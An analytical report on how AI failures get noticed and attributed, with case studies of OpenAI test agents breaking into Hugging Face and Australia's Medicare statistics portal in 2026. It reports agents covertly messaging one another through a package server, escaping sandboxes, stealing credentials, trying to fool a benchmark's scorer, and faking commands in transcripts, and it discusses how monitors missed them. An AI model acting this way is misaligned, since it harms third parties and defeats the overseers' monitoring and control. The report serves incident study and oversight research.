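# Whether AI failures are noticed and traced to AI: detection, attribution and warning shots

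## What must happen before an AI failure becomes a warning

In writing about AI safety, a warning shot is an event that an AI system causes, that stops short of catastrophe, and that makes people markedly more concerned about the risks of AI. Warning shots matter to AI policy because many people want stronger evidence of danger before they accept costly limits on the technology, and a frightening accident that most people survive would provide it. A common comparison is nuclear power. *What is a "warning shot"?*, a page on the AI risk Q&A site AISafety.info, cites the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a turning point in how the American public saw nuclear risk.

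Unlike a nuclear reactor accident, many AI failures set off no alarms and leave doubt about what caused them. Before an AI failure can become a warning, someone must notice that something has gone wrong, find out that AI caused it, identify the system and who ran it, and tell the public, who must then understand what they have been told. If any of these steps is missed, the failure may do real damage without warning anyone.

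### The term and its neighbours

AISafety.info credits the first use of "warning shot" in AI safety to *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano on how humanity might lose control of AI. Christiano writes that society may not manage a response "until we have a clear warning shot", and that if people get good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized warning shot. The essay does not define the term, presumably because Christiano expected readers to understand it from ordinary English. The phrase is common enough that it may well have an earlier, forgotten use in AI safety, so Christiano's is best described as the earliest known.

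Definitions came later, and they differ on how much harm and how much alarm an event needs. In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, Kokotajlo (2020) required an event to change the minds of more than half of the relevant people, such as officials and AI researchers, who had previously dismissed existential risk from AI (human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). One reply called that a high bar, since even COVID-19 would probably not meet it as a warning about pandemics. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Warning shot* reserves the term for a global catastrophe that raises concern about later ones, and uses "warning sign" for anything that raises concern, whether or not it is a catastrophe. AISafety.info gives both a narrow sense, which requires something like mass death, and a broad one, which includes an AI that harms nobody but frightens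 people by trying to break out of its safeguards. The broad sense is the practical one for discussing the events of 2026.

All these definitions depend on how people react. The essayist Gwern, quoted by a reader of Holly Elmore's *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, objects that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By that reasoning, someone who promises to worry about AI once there is a warning shot has promised only to be convinced by whatever convinces them. Gwern is right about this, but the term still works as a label that people apply afterwards, much as historians use "turning point".

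A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If an agent starts to delete a company's customer records and fails only because its password has expired, that is a near miss even if nobody finds out. It becomes a warning shot only if people hear of it and grow more worried. Gwern points out that they may instead grow less worried, reasoning that the danger must be exaggerated because nothing bad happened. In aviation, international rules require investigators to look into near misses without assigning blame, according to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

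The phrase "fire alarm", from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), has a different meaning again. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do intellectual work as broadly as a person can. The essay opens with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did not react, even when the smoke made them cough. A student alone responded 75% of the time, and a student sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it creates common knowledge, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under the door. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

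On this account, there are many signs of approaching AGI but no fire alarm, because people can always argue about what any one sign means. AISafety.info's companion page *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* compares fire alarms with warning shots. An AI that tries to break out of a laboratory is a typical warning shot. An AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would have been a fire alarm if people had agreed in advance that this meant human-level reasoning was close, but they had not. Earlier milestones such as chess and Go had not settled the question either.

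### Agents, logs and who can read them

An ordinary chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent is an AI model that takes actions to complete a task, such as running code, visiting websites or sending messages. Software around the model gives it the task, carries out the action the model chooses, reports the result back and repeats the cycle, perhaps hundreds of times. A mistake can therefore reach a stranger's computer before anyone has read what the model wrote.

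Most people use a powerful model by sending requests over the internet to the company that developed it. Each request leaves a log of the input, output, time and account. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes an "observability gap" in this arrangement. A victim who sees odd traffic or unwanted messages from a misbehaving agent cannot tell which model or account is behind them. The developer can see the model's inputs and outputs, but not what the agent went on to do to somebody else's website.

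No staff could read all these logs, so developers use monitors, automated systems that check a model's activity and raise an alert when something looks wrong. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of them. Fast filters screen requests and answers, slower and more thorough ones re-examine whatever the first ones flag, and periodic checks search accumulated logs for patterns the fast filters cannot catch. People still have to sort the alerts, and a more sensitive monitor produces more false alarms. Developers can also search old logs for failures that nobody noticed at the time, which is called a retrospective review.

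Who holds the evidence changes when a developer uses a model internally for testing, training or staff work, often before release. The developer is then also the agent's operator and can hold nearly all the records, while outsiders know only about effects that reach their own systems. Several of the 2026 cases began with internal use, and they are better evidence about what happens inside AI companies than about the products those companies sell.

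Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the developer has no logs of what it does. If the user rents the model from a hosting company, that company may have records. If the user runs it on private hardware, no outside company has any. Chocron and colleagues leave such agents out of their scheme for tracing harm because there is nobody to ask for records.

### From failure to warning, step by step

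A failure has to occur before it can become a warning. If an AI office assistant would delete the wrong folder when given access to the shared drive, the flaw stays unseen until someone grants that access. For the gravest failures, Kokotajlo doubted that a survivable event would happen at all, seeing only a very narrow range between an AI too stupid to do frightening damage and one too clever to fail if it tried to take over. Someone who replied disagreed and expected plenty of smaller scandals first, with AI employees embezzling funds and AI assistants threatening their users. *Preparing for a warning shot* adds that developers now retrain and replace models so often that a single system may never have the long-term coherence a patient plot requires. Kokotajlo's doubt applies to takeover attempts, whereas agents that break into systems or ignore restrictions have already appeared.

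Someone then has to detect the failure. If an agent that pays a small firm's bills pays one invoice twice and nobody reconciles the account that month, the firm loses the money without noticing. Even professional operations miss things. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. That figure covers only reported incidents, so it cannot show how many both people and monitors missed.

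Attribution to AI, the finding that an AI system caused an event or materially helped to cause it, can go wrong even when the harm is plain. For example, the owner of a web shop that crashes under a flood of requests might blame the hosting company when the requests came from an AI agent comparing prices. Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines the same mistake on a much larger scale. In her scenario, an AI in charge of intensive-care equipment causes several thousand deaths across many hospitals. One hospital reports a power outage, another a bad firmware update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators establish the cause, much of the public has moved on. The scenario is invented, but it is ordinary for institutions to see only part of an event and settle on a familiar explanation. Gomez and colleagues designed a procedure for deciding which incidents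 deserve international attention. Its first test is whether AI was a causal factor, and an incident that fails gets no further scrutiny, so an early mistake about attribution can exclude an incident that deserves attention.

If the shop's owner does come to suspect an agent, the next step is to trace it, which means finding out which model was responsible and who ran it. The server's records hold network addresses and times but don't identify the model or the account. Chocron and colleagues, who use a similar example, acknowledge that investigators can trace a single case by combining platform records, infrastructure logs, payment trails and court orders. They worry that agents can produce incidents faster than investigators can reconstruct them one at a time. They propose placing a distinctive string, such as an odd reference code, in something the agent is about to read, then asking the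 company hosting the model to search a narrow window of its logs for that string. No method this direct was available in July 2026, when an agent from an internal OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Someone who knows about the AI's role in a failure must then disclose it. For example, a travel company might learn that its AI booking agent has cancelled two hundred holidays, refund the customers and apologise for "a technical problem". The apology would be true, but it would not tell customers that an AI had cancelled their bookings. The organisation with the best records often has the most to lose from publishing them, and it may not know everything that happened. Gomez and colleagues describe cases in which a developer can see its model give dangerous help but not any harm that follows, because the harm happens outside its systems.

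Last, the public has to understand what it hears. If the travel company admits that an AI agent cancelled the holidays, the local paper may treat the story as a joke about a dim robot. Mariami Tkeshelashvili of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, says in IST's *Q&A* (2026) that some signs of AI slipping out of human control already appear in products, where people often dismiss them as "glitches". *Will there be warning shots?*, a page that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says people also dismissed laboratory tests in which models lied or tried to escape, partly because the models did so only some of the time and in contrived settings. Elmore argues that such an event will surprise people but mean nothing to them unless they already have a picture of the danger.

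These steps do not always happen separately or in order. A developer that finds its own agent's misconduct in its logs can detect, attribute and trace the event in one afternoon, so that only disclosure and understanding remain. A victim may go to the newspapers long before anyone has traced the event.

### MIRI's criteria, and events that AI did not cause

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an immediate halt to the push towards AI smarter than humans, published a framework in 2026 with eight criteria for judging possible warning shots. Under this framework, a warning shot succeeds only if it leads to effective action, not just concern.

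- Likely: the event is plausible on present understanding.
- Timely: it comes while there is still time to prevent something worse.
- Visceral: people notice it and it makes an impression.
- Sudden: it strikes over a short period, so that people do not get used to it by degrees.
- Unexpected: it falls well outside what its audience had thought plausible.
- Attribution: people perceive AI as the cause.
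- Backlash: it turns people against further AI development, where another event might make them want more of it.
- Response availability: a well-formed policy already exists, with advocates in a position to promote it.

MIRI grades each kind of event as a pass, a fail or uncertain on every condition except the last, which depends more on the state of politics than on the event. For instance, a pandemic that began with AI help would be visceral and sudden, but MIRI doubts that anyone could show AI's part in it.

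The backlash criterion reflects MIRI's own aim, and people with other aims would drop it. One commenter on Elmore's essay argues that accidents are useful mainly to engineers, who can study a real failure in detail, as air-crash investigators do. On that view, good logs and accurate tracing matter far more than public anger.

MIRI's attribution criterion explicitly requires only that people believe AI was responsible, because voters and officials act on what they think happened. This allows two opposite errors. People can blame a power cut for deaths that an AI caused, so that a real failure warns nobody, or they can blame AI for something it did not do. Suppose a worn cable knocks out a city's traffic lights, a rumour spreads that "the AI" did it, and the council bans AI from traffic control. When the public learns about the cable, it may be more sceptical of the next report of an AI failure,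 even if that report is true.

Blame can also fall on parties close to the cause rather than on the cause itself. MIRI expects that if armed police robots hurt people, anger might fall on the manufacturers and police departments rather than on the AI developers whose work made the robots possible. *Will there be warning shots?* cites a more extreme precedent, in which the United States invaded Iraq after the attacks of September 11, 2001, although Iraq's government had little to do with them. Some officials already wanted to topple that government, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. A perceived cause can therefore be enough for a government to act, but counting how often AI fails requires finding out what happened, which is slower.

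### Why a quiet year proves little

The chance that a failure becomes a warning is a product of conditional probabilities, each one applying only to the failures that got through the steps before it. Take some invented numbers. Somebody detects 60% of serious AI failures. Investigators attribute half of the detected ones to AI and trace them to a system. The public hears about 70% of those, and understands half of what it hears about. Then

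P(warning | failure) = 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105,

or about one in ten. None of the four numbers looks alarming on its own. Perfect detection, with everything else unchanged, would raise the result only to 0.175. Even if attribution and tracing count as separate steps, and each of the resulting five works nine times in ten, about 41% of failures still warn nobody.

When failures are unlikely to be recognised, a year with no recognised failures is also weak evidence that none happened. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 serious failures happen in an average year and that each independently has a 5% chance of public recognition. The expected number of recognised failures is 20 × 0.05 = 1 a year. Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, so the probability of a year with no recognised failures is e^-1, or about 37%, and more than one year in three would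 appear to have had no serious failures.

In a much safer world, with only 2 such failures a year and the same 5% chance of recognising each, the probability of a silent year is e^-0.1, or about 90%. A silent year is about two and a half times as likely there as in the dangerous world, which makes it weak evidence for the safer one. Someone who began with even odds between the two worlds should move to about 71% for the safer world after one silent year. If the public recognised half of all failures, the dangerous world would produce a silent year only about once in 22,000 years, so a single silent year would almost rule that world out.

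Several quiet years in a row are stronger evidence than one. Even if only 5% of failures are recognised, the probability of three quiet years in a row is about 5% in the dangerous world and 74% in the safer one. But this calculation assumes that failures go unrecognised independently of one another and that the chance of recognition stays constant. If every monitor misses the same kinds of failure, or if a developer stops publishing what it finds, the failures go unrecognised together, and further quiet years add almost no evidence.

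## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and worked out that an AI agent system was behind it, but could not tell whose. OpenAI had the records that would have shown this, but did not connect them with the attack until a week after it ended. Both companies later published accounts detailed enough to follow the case date by date.

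The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that ask a model to turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off to measure the most its models could do, according to the technical report it published on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, but in a test configuration, so this was a case of internal use.

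### Warnings inside OpenAI, May to early July

The first warnings came in May 2026, while OpenAI was training new models as agents. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and many of these had no internet access. To let the agents install software, OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, JFrog's package store, which OpenAI ran on its own servers. Agents that should have been working alone began leaving each other notes there, and by 26 May some were using it to reach the internet. OpenAI reports that around that time an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say which team this was or what the team did next.

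On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries connections to many machines to see which ones answer. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation run whose AI agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and as a route into the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run, even though responders had detected the misconduct and attributed it to AI. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Perhaps the scan looked less alarming because the run was a test of hacking skill.

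Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. After an alert the next day, responders found signs of an administrator-level takeover, including an unauthorised user account. They took the server offline, rebuilt it, withdrew the agents' shared login and blocked the flaw the agents had exploited. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

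The repair fixed a server but did not change the agents' behaviour. According to OpenAI, the existence of the message board and the significance of agents talking to each other "were not apparent" to the leaders in charge of incident response. Responders had described such a message board eight days before the July alert, but the information did not reach the people who decided to restart the tests. In the technical report, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it writes that they "should" have.

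### What Hugging Face could see

The agents first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face production server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July and began running their own commands there that afternoon. Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July and announced the intrusion on Thursday 16 July.

Hugging Face uses a language model to pick out the signals in its security records that deserve attention. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a correlation between several of these signals revealed the intrusion. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that alerts reached people more slowly over the weekend of the intrusion.

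Much of the attack was over before Hugging Face shut the agents out. About 700 agents had taken part, and a large share of them stopped running at the same moment, around 01:30 UTC on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an external process killed them, but do not know what it was.

Hugging Face then had to work out what the intruder had done, and much of its evidence came from a machine it did not own. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's explanation that it reconstructed the attack from logs on a code sandbox the agent had used. The agents appear to have hijacked this sandbox from a customer of the cloud company Modal. The logs showed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face used its own analysis agents to put the events in order, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys.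 This took hours rather than the days the company would normally have expected.

Hugging Face had first sent the material to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Analysing an attack requires giving the model large amounts of what the attacker used, such as break-in commands and malicious code, and the filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own hardware, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Two weeks later, Wijk and colleagues had the same problem inside OpenAI, where filters on GPT-5.6 Sol obstructed their inquiry until OpenAI let them use the model without the filters.

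By 16 July Hugging Face had attributed the intrusion to AI. It described an autonomous agent framework that had carried out thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, and it thought the framework looked like a security-research tool, which was close to the truth. It did not know which model was involved, and wondered whether the attacker had tricked a commercial model into ignoring its safeguards or had used an open-weight model without any. Both guesses assume that someone wanted to attack Hugging Face, which leaves out the possibility of a developer's own test in which nobody had ordered an attack. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, citing Reuters, adds that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised what had happened.

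### How the two investigations met

After the announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected any OpenAI data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by Willison (2026), gives the date as 16 July, based on an OpenAI conference talk.) Twelve days earlier, OpenAI's own responders had dealt with test agents that had taken over a server. Hugging Face was now describing autonomous agents with what looked like a security-research tool, but OpenAI did not connect the two incidents. The staff who wrote to Hugging Face may not have been those who had rebuilt the server.

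OpenAI's inquiry began with a separate alert at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, when a security tool detected unusual activity involving Artifactory's roles in the system that manages identities and permissions. Agents were by then attacking OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI states that this activity played no part in the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Responders linked the alert to ExploitGym and began stopping runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself.

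At this stage OpenAI still saw no link with Hugging Face. The link emerged from the clean-up:

1. Responders examined a file that the agents had stored on an outside platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The file led them to a single user's account there. The agents had got into it with a leaked credential and were using it as a depot.
2. On 20 July, among files preserved from that account, responders found Hugging Face credentials. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them.
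3. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them, while responding to the intrusion it had announced on 16 July.
4. Hugging Face also reported that the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, and the same Organization 1 account, had turned up in its own investigation.

The leaked credential is the weakest of these matches, because two unconnected intruders can find the same one. OpenAI writes only that the overlap made it "possible" that both companies were investigating one incident. The shared storage account is harder to explain as coincidence, and the server name is harder still, because the machine was OpenAI's. The server name accidentally served the purpose that Chocron and colleagues intend for a planted string.

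Hugging Face's own evidence therefore contained a clue that pointed to OpenAI. It is unclear from the two companies' accounts when Hugging Face found the server name and whether it knew whose server it was. OpenAI was a customer, so traffic from it may not have seemed suspicious. Wijk and colleagues found that Hugging Face had turned some of the agents away as bots on 10 July because their requests came from an OpenAI server.

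OpenAI made its role public on 21 July in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (OpenAI, 2026). The post identified the models and the benchmark, which Hugging Face could not have done from its own logs. For the next few weeks, Hugging Face published more than OpenAI did. It followed its first announcement with a technical timeline on 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Hugging Face, 2026). *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared that timeline, 23 pages when printed, with the seven bullet points OpenAI had just released. When OpenAI published its full report, five weeks after its first post, it described the incident as a "warning shot".

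The developer's records also changed the explanation of the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI had publicly said the same on 21 July. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. Many agents already had a way to produce the answers but believed that the scorer would reject those answers.

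### OpenAI's claim about monitoring

Besides its security tools, OpenAI has monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. Before the incident, these covered many of OpenAI's most advanced training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the attack took place. OpenAI claims in its August post that if its "currently deployed" monitoring had been running at the time, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

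The timing is believable, because more than three days passed between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and their first theft of data from Hugging Face, and they wrote openly about cheating during that time. It is less clear which monitor OpenAI means. "Currently deployed" refers to late August, after OpenAI had expanded the system in response to the incident. OpenAI also reviewed its old records with monitors it had adjusted in hindsight to catch the kinds of behaviour involved. It does not explain how far the deployed system shares those adjustments, which matters because a monitor tuned on known failures will do well at finding them again. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate and does not identify the event that would have triggered the page.

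There is also some evidence about the older monitoring, but it is hard to interpret. The message board first appeared during training runs in May, when OpenAI was monitoring many of its training runs. OpenAI does not make clear whether it was monitoring these. If it was, the monitors either missed the message board or raised alerts that led to nothing. If it was not, the gap in coverage extended beyond the July evaluations.

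Detection also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, agents had faked some of their actions, so that the transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. The fakes they found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read, which is hard to reconcile with the altered results in transcripts OpenAI supplied. The discrepancy may not matter much for this claim, because the monitors read the agents' reasoning, which the agents made little effort to disguise.

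The claim's biggest weakness is that an alert is useless unless somebody acts on it. OpenAI had an alert on 27 June and its staff interpreted it correctly, but the run continued. OpenAI has since required responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had existed in June and staff had applied it to the port sweep, they might have stopped the run two weeks before the breach without any new monitor.

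### The METR and Redwood Research inquiry

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their own estimate.

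For their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit OpenAI added a set of 1,196, some of which they already had, but only because they had pointed out how incomplete the earlier sets were. The new set used a simpler rule and included every transcript from the relevant ExploitGym runs that mentioned the main message board. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board itself. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, which is strong coverage for an inquiry that depended on the developer for its evidence.

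Three people could not read all this, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues caught these agents making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. One reviewing agent played down an obviously malicious change that an agent under review had proposed to Hugging Face's code. The investigators saw no sign that the reviewing agents were deliberately lying, but doubt they would have spotted it.

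OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited verbatim quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from over a hundred in the private version, and withheld some figures and details about how the research model was trained. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

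The limits on scope matter more here than the redactions. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dates from 7 July or later. The investigators saw only one transcript from before Artifactory was rebuilt. They could not run the research model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. Their remit excluded the events of May, the attack on OpenAI's own network after 13 July, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's investigation. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it was published. The public account of the sighting in late May, the advice on 27 June and what the leaders knew in July therefore relies on OpenAI's statements, as does the claim about monitoring.

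A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for these terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and suggested that the law might have to require it after serious incidents. Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent. Both views are reasonable, because OpenAI let outsiders read over a thousand unredacted transcripts within weeks of the attack but also decided which questions they could ask.

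### A less capable victim, or fewer traces

Hugging Face is an AI company whose security staff could use an open-weight model in a difficult investigation at short notice. A firm that sells accounting software might have noticed some stolen credentials, replaced them and recorded a break-in by unknown hackers, since human intruders also use leaked credentials and software flaws. Much of the evidence pointing to AI was the number of actions and their spread across many sandboxes, which Hugging Face could see because it had recovered the logs. Without the logs, it might have detected the intrusion but never attributed it to AI.

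OpenAI would probably still have discovered its agents' part in the attack if the victim had noticed nothing. The alert of 19 July did not depend on Hugging Face, and the stolen credentials would have led OpenAI to contact the victim anyway. But a victim with poor records could not have supplied the matching server name or storage account, so OpenAI would have had to reconstruct the attack from its own transcripts, which described it at length. OpenAI would also have been free to decide how much to tell the public, since nobody outside the company would have known about the attack.

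It would have been less certain that the intrusion would be traced to OpenAI's agents if they had stopped on 13 July. They set off the alert of 19 July by going on to attack OpenAI. Without that alert, OpenAI would have had only Hugging Face's announcement, which had not led it to suspect its own agents. Tracing the intrusion would then have depended on Hugging Face or the FBI recognising the server name and asking OpenAI about it.

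Smaller intrusions from the same period left fewer traces. On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used leaked credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and had entered a few more accounts during other evaluations. OpenAI said it found these intrusions in its own review and was still notifying the services' owners. Hugging Face may also have missed an earlier misuse of its platform. According to OpenAI, on 26 May agents used leaked Hugging Face credentials to create a repository there and run a small program that relayed their internet traffic. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this with the July attack, and Hugging Face did not mention it in its announcement on 16 July. OpenAI's wider review later found another intrusion, into Australia's Medicare statistics portal.

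## The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia, the government agency that runs the country's national health insurance scheme, Medicare, publishes health statistics on a website called the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into non-public parts of that site. Services Australia learned of this in September from an email from OpenAI, and no public account suggests that anyone at the agency had noticed anything before then.

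Much of what is known about the timing comes from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released them through parliament on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of the main events.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time (still 18 June in the United States), it then gained access to the Medicare portal. The model was unreleased and ran without the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models, so this was another case of internal use.

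The government and OpenAI describe the agent's purpose slightly differently. According to the government, OpenAI's research team was using the agent for research on the internet (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI describes the activity as internal training and evaluation. Both may be true if the research question was an exercise for the model. In both versions, nobody told the agent to break into a government website.

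### From the breach to the public

The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. The dates below are Australian.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days at most |
| Internal record to email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days at least |
| Email to first reading | 10 to 11 September | 35.5 hours |
| First reading to prime minister's office | 11 to 19 September | about 8 days |
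| Prime minister's office to public announcement | 19 to 24 September | about 5 days |

The gap between breach and notification is often given as 84 days, as in the headline of Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). That figure counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone the gap is 83 days, still most of the 97 days.

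### Why OpenAI did not find the breach until August

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August and may have found it a little earlier. The team found it in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI began looking for such incidents only after the Hugging Face intrusion, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026). OpenAI connected its agents with that intrusion on 20 July, so it was probably not looking during the first month after the Medicare breach. It then found the breach within about three weeks.

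Nothing raised an alarm in June because the Medicare agent, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, was supposed to use the internet, and its task called for requests to a government statistics site. An alert for unexpected internet access would have been useless. To detect the breach, a monitor would have had to pick out the few requests that tried to make the server do something it should not.

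Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, told Coker that the main lesson was how long both OpenAI and the Australian government took to detect the breach. Sharma argued that if OpenAI, with its resources, could not see in real time that its agent was probing someone else's system, other organisations should assume that they cannot either, unless they specifically monitor what their agents do.

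Searching old records is a slow and expensive substitute. By early October, OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day on its review, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Its AI models were using around 7,000 dedicated processors to search about 50 petabytes of data. The review goes back to November 2025. Few other developers could pay for a search on that scale, and OpenAI itself might not have started one if the July agents had been harder to notice.

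### Why OpenAI waited another month

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October that the second delay happened because the company wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to the organisations affected. He said OpenAI had since learned that it was better to tell people early, even with partial information.

This is believable, since a company that reports a break-in before it knows what the intruder touched may have to correct itself in public. But OpenAI could have foreseen the risk of waiting. The flaw the agent had used was still there when Services Australia tested for it in mid-September, about twelve weeks after the breach, and anyone else who found it during that time could have used it too. For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew about the flaw while the agency that could fix it did not. A short warning in August, with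 the details to follow, would have been enough.

Dave Orr, head of safeguards at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, told the same committee that Anthropic would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". He said Anthropic had searched for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none, so that claim had not yet been tested with the Australian government.

### An email that resembled a bug report

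OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, which was Wednesday morning in California. It went to an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Many organisations have an address like this where outsiders can report weaknesses in a website. Staff then check whether the weakness is real and how urgently it needs fixing. This process works well for weaknesses nobody has used, but it is a poor way for a company to tell a government that the company's own software has already broken in.

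The wording also made the email easy to underestimate. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" and said that one of its models had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password, which someone reading quickly could have taken for a research finding. OpenAI then disclosed that the model had used the flaw to read internal files and create a file on the server, so a careful reader could tell that there had been an intrusion. It also offered a briefing and supporting evidence. TechRadar mocked the email's tone in *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*, including the way OpenAI wished the government the "best".

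The email arrived before dawn on Thursday, but nobody at Services Australia noticed it until the cybersecurity team found it at 2:12 p.m. on Friday, during what the agency calls a "daily sweep" of the inbox. A sweep on Thursday afternoon should have caught it, so either the team skipped a day or somebody passed over the message. Information Age does not say which.

### From the inbox to the prime minister

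The team began sorting the report on Friday afternoon. After the weekend, on Monday 14 September, staff started checking whether the vulnerability was real, and Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, first warned other technology executives of "a potential vulnerability". Analysts worked on it overnight, and the team confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. A report reached the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical body for cyber security, the same day.

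The prime minister's office did not hear until nine days after the email, which would be Saturday 19 September. Nor did the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute, whose work the incident plainly concerned. The way OpenAI framed the report may explain part of the delay. Services Australia was trying to find out whether its website had a flaw, which its own technicians could check and fix. The news that mattered to the prime minister was that an American company's AI agent had broken into a government system. OpenAI had already admitted that, so officials could have passed it on before anyone tested the flaw.

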